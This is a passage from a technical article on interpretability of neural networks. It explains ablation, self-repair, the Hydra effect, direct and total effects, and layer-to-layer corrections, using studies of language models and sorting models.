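| Nothing | 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 | Correct |
| Head 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Correct |
| Head 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Correct |
| Both heads | −2 | Wrong |

Removing either head alone does not reduce accuracy, but removing both reduces it to zero. Anyone who removed only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is necessary.

### Not needed and not used

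A model needs a head if removing that head makes the model fail. It uses a head if the head's output affects what the intact model computes. The model in the table uses both heads, although it doesn't need either one.

Now suppose that head 2 adds nothing in the intact model and adds its 4 points only when head 1's output is missing. The lead is 3 in the intact model, 3 without head 2, 2 without head 1, and −2 without both. Accuracy after each removal is the same as before, even though head 2 is now only a backup, so we cannot use accuracy to distinguish a head that is always active from one that becomes active only after a removal.

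Self-repair occurs when a later component changes its output in a way that makes up for a missing one. Only later components can do this. If head 1 is in the first layer and head 2 is in the second, head 1 runs before head 2, so removing head 2 cannot change head 1's output. The heads in the table need no self-repair, since each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present.

A single-stage label therefore leaves open whether the intact model uses its second attention layer.

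### Two stages that can each do a lookup

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, trained small models in which an active stage turned out to be dispensable. The models are hybrids of attention layers and recurrent layers, which process tokens in order and pass on a running memory. In a typical task, the prompt contains pairs such as "Anna Oslo" and "Ben Rome" and ends with one of the names. After a final "Anna", the correct answer is Oslo. The lookup takes two steps:

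1. The recurrent layer brings the name Anna to the position of Oslo, which Cheng and colleagues call carrying.
2. At the final Anna, the attention layer finds the position that now contains this name and copies Oslo from it.

This is how an induction head works, except that a recurrent layer replaces the earlier attention head. A recurrent layer and the attention layer after it form one stage. The models have two stages, but every task in this comparison requires only one lookup, so one stage could be enough.

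Cheng and colleagues compared two training schedules, each with five seeds and 1,800 steps. In the serial schedule, stage 2 receives the output of stage 1 from the start, as in ordinary training. The stagewise-to-serial schedule has three phases:

- For 600 steps, both stages receive the bare embeddings, and each learns to do the tasks without the other.
- For the next 500 steps, the training gradually adds stage 1's output to stage 2's input. An extra loss term keeps stage 2 working even when stage 1 contributes little.
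- For the last 700 steps, the model trains in the ordinary way, with the stages in series.

To measure carrying, they take the recurrent layer's output at Oslo from a prompt with a different preceding name, scale it to the usual size, and insert it into the original run. The carrying score is the resulting fall in the correct answer's lead over the wrong city. They also cut stage 1 and measured the lead that remained. The results, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

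| Schedule | Stage 1 carrying | Stage 2 carrying | Lead after cutting stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 10.85 ± 1.48 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.14 ± 0.58 |
| Stagewise-to-serial | 7.26 ± 2.26 | 5.15 ± 1.57 | 8.07 ± 2.33 |

The serial models use stage 1 and need it, since without it they have practically no preference between the two cities. The stagewise models also use stage 1, because inserting the wrong name there lowers the correct answer's lead by 7.26 points. But they don't need it, at least on average, since the correct answer still leads by an average of 8.07 points when stage 1 is removed. The two interventions give different results because a wrong name supports the wrong city, while after a cut stage 2 can still do the lookup by itself.

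A model can have a positive average lead and still answer some prompts wrongly, and without the lead before head removal, we can't tell how much the removal reduced it. The intact models' accuracy would hardly have shown the difference, since in a separate comparison of the same two schedules, intact models scored 98.1 and 99.1 percent on recall.

The comparison removes only stage 1, whereas the sorting test removes the later layer, stage 2. Without stage 2, a serial model would presumably still do the lookup, since its stage 2 contributes nothing. A stagewise model might too, because its stage 1 also learned to do the tasks on its own. Both would then count as single-stage, even though stage 2 is active in the stagewise model.

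Serial training probably leaves stage 2 idle because the earlier part removes most of the error before the later part has learned anything, which is also the reason Gatmiry and colleagues suggest for single-stage sorting models. Cheng and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. In a larger hybrid trained on ordinary text, they weakened the earlier stage's access to the preceding token for the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps. At the end of training, the earlier stage's carrying score was 0.19 instead of 3.27, and the later stage's was 6.89 instead of 0.04. This result comes from a single seed.

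A model can have two working stages and still be unable to use them in sequence. Cheng and colleagues also tested chains such as Anna, Oslo, Norway, in which the result of one lookup is the starting point of the next. Two-stage models trained only on single lookups chose the right end of an unseen chain 48.8 percent of the time, where guessing between the two candidates would give 50 percent. Models also trained on the intermediate and final answers reached 98 percent. In these models, neither stage could replace the other. Removing stage 1's attention layer lowered accuracy on the final answer by 45.5 percentage points, and removing stage 2's lowered it by 48.5. Either drop leaves accuracy close to guessing if the score is again a choice between two candidates.

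### Direct and total effect

To detect self-repair, one can compare two ways of measuring what a component contributes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take both from causal inference:

- The total effect of a removal is the change in a token's score when all later components recompute their outputs.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact model.

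In a two-layer model, let w be the readout's vector for the correct token, so that w · v is the amount a vector v adds to the token's score. If the normalization factor stays fixed, setting a₂ to zero has these effects:

direct effect = −w · a₂

total effect = −w · a₂ + w · (m₂′ − m₂)

They differ because the second MLP's output changes from m₂ to m₂′. Normalization also contributes if it adjusts to the removal.

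Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but the score falls by only 0.2 when they remove the head. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the head supported the correct token, a negative value means that removing it also made later components contribute less to that token's score. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

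A head's direct effect does not fully measure how much the model uses it either. A head may add nothing directly to the correct token's score but supply information that a later MLP uses to produce the answer. Its direct effect is then zero, even though removing it could make the model fail.

### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the score of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

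"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, since the damage can spread to later layers. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal than before. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that supported that token was missing.

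At layer 23, a linear relation between direct effect and compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. This figure measures how regularly compensation followed direct effect, not how much of the lost score it restored. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout caused the backup heads it found in GPT-2 small. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network may learn to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

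Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on general text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens. For many heads, later components partly compensated for the removal. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's score rose after the removal. This compensation, called self-repair, also occurred in other models, especially for heads in later layers.

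Part of the compensation comes from normalization, since a removal that shortens the residual stream also enlarges what remains of it. If the factor that normalization divides by falls from S to S′, the correct token's score changes as follows:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · old score + (S/S′) · direct effect

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough figure. Zero ablation is particularly likely to cause this offset. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ exceeded 1 for every token with zero ablation and for about 91 percent when the head's output was replaced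 with its output from other text.

But rescaling at the readout leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot restore a correct prediction lost by removing a head. In the example, the correct token's score would fall to 9.69, while a rival with a score of 9.8 would rise to 9.996 and be predicted instead. This kind of self-repair therefore does not affect tests based on accuracy.

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe, which they call anti-erasure, involves single neurons in the MLPs. Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3x instead of x. On over 40 percent of the tokens they examined for one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible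 changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

Neither mechanism requires a spare component. Rushing and Nanda also discuss the possibility that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to the others that it is done. If that head is removed, so is its signal, and a later head takes over. This fits the backup heads in GPT-2 small. However, they mention what they call anecdotal evidence that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

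### Corrections in intact models

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers routinely undo part of the previous layer's output even when no component has been removed. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

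To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output began to point in the same direction as the missing vector, partly replacing it instead of cancelling it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the usual corrections.

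The corrections are selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to small changes in its input by a matrix and calculated the matrix's eigenvalues λ. A small change Δ along an eigenvector becomes Δ + λΔ in the stream after the layer, so λ = −1 cancels the change and λ = 0.5 amplifies it by half. For the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the eigenvalues clustered near these two values. For neighbouring layers that do not oppose each other, they clustered around 0.

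These results make anti-erasure less surprising, because an MLP that normally cancels part of an earlier output has less to cancel when a component is removed. They cannot fully explain it, because GPT-2 did not show the systematic opposition between neighbouring layers, yet Rushing and Nanda found neurons in GPT-2 small that compensated for a missing head.

Some researchers still infer compensation from a small loss of accuracy alone. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to manipulate a language model. Removing the six heads they ranked as most important lowered its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by no more than 0.015 from about 0.91. They suggest that the rest of the network compensates and leave this for future work. But the six heads may have contributed little that the other heads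 did not already supply. Comparing direct and total effects would help decide between the two explanations.

### What skipping a layer does to later layers

Large language models have many layers, so one can also examine how the later ones respond to a missing layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems:

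1. Run the model normally and record the vector cₗ that each layer l adds to the stream.
2. Run it again but skip one layer, and record the new vectors cₗ′ of the later layers.
3. Calculate the relative change, ‖cₗ − cₗ′‖ / ‖cₗ‖, for each later layer.

Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping a layer changed the outputs of later layers. They took the largest change over all positions and problems, so that a layer that rarely uses an earlier result would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later outputs substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the layers in the second half were just as important for the model's predictions. They conclude that these layers make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

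Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top, so layers in the second half hardly produce intermediate results for later tokens. Harder problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not seem to use more layers.

The second half of the model thus resembles two heads in parallel, because the prediction depends on its layers but they use little of one another's output. The layers are not redundant, since removing a late layer can cause damage that the others do not repair, even if no later layer builds on it.

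The weak reactions among late layers are compatible with the strong Hydra effect at layer 23 of 32, because the two studies measure different things. Csordás and colleagues measure the change in a layer's whole output, whereas McGrath and colleagues track the score of one token. A small change in a long vector can still matter for one token if it lies in a direction that affects that token's score. The studies also used different models and kinds of prompts, so we cannot tell from them how much self-repair to expect in the second half of a given model.

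*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models trained on protein sequences. In most of them, as in language models, skipping early layers changed later layers much more than skipping late ones did. In ESM3, however, skipping layers in the first half also had fairly little effect, so where skipping has the strongest effect can depend on the model.

### What can take over in a sorting model

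In the two-layer sorting models, no attention follows the second head, so the Hydra effect, in which another attention layer compensates for the removed one, cannot occur. Only the second MLP can change its output after the removal in a way that affects accuracy.

The second MLP could still hide the fact that the intact model used its second head. Suppose the correct number's lead comes from these sources (the values are invented, and normalization is left out):

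| Source | Intact model | Second head removed |
|---|---|---|
| e + a₁ + m₁ | 3 | 3 |
| Second head | 4 | 0 |
| Second MLP | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Removing the head has a direct effect of −4 but a total effect of only −1, because the second MLP makes up 3 points. If the same happened in every prediction, sequence accuracy would stay at 100 percent and the model would count as single-stage, even though its second head contributed more to the lead than any other component.

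The label would still correctly describe what the model needs, because the second MLP cannot bring in information from other positions, however much its output changes. But it could be a mistake to infer that the intact model also works in one stage.

The inference is probably correct for most single-stage models, because their second head almost never attends to the predicted number, though that head may still have a smaller role. In the sorting models, the second head could have taken over when Gatmiry and colleagues removed the first attention layer, but every model failed. This does not prove that the second head lacks the ability, because the removal gave it unfamiliar input.

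In the four-layer models, a later attention layer could in principle take over from an earlier one that has been removed. Classifying these models by removing layers from the end largely avoids this problem. Removing any single attention layer except the fourth makes the models fail, which looks more like disruption of later computation than self-repair. In models with several heads per layer, heads in the same layer cannot respond to one another's removal.

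To find out whether a single-stage model uses its second head, one could measure how much a₂ and m₂ add to the correct number's lead over the highest-scoring wrong number, then set a₂ to zero and measure the second MLP's contribution again. If a₂ adds almost nothing and the second MLP's contribution hardly changes, the head is probably idle. A useful second test would be to force the second head to attend to a different number, as Gatmiry and colleagues did in two-stage models. Like swapping the names in the lookup models, this gives the model wrong information instead of none, so an active head should affect the scores even if the model can sort without it.
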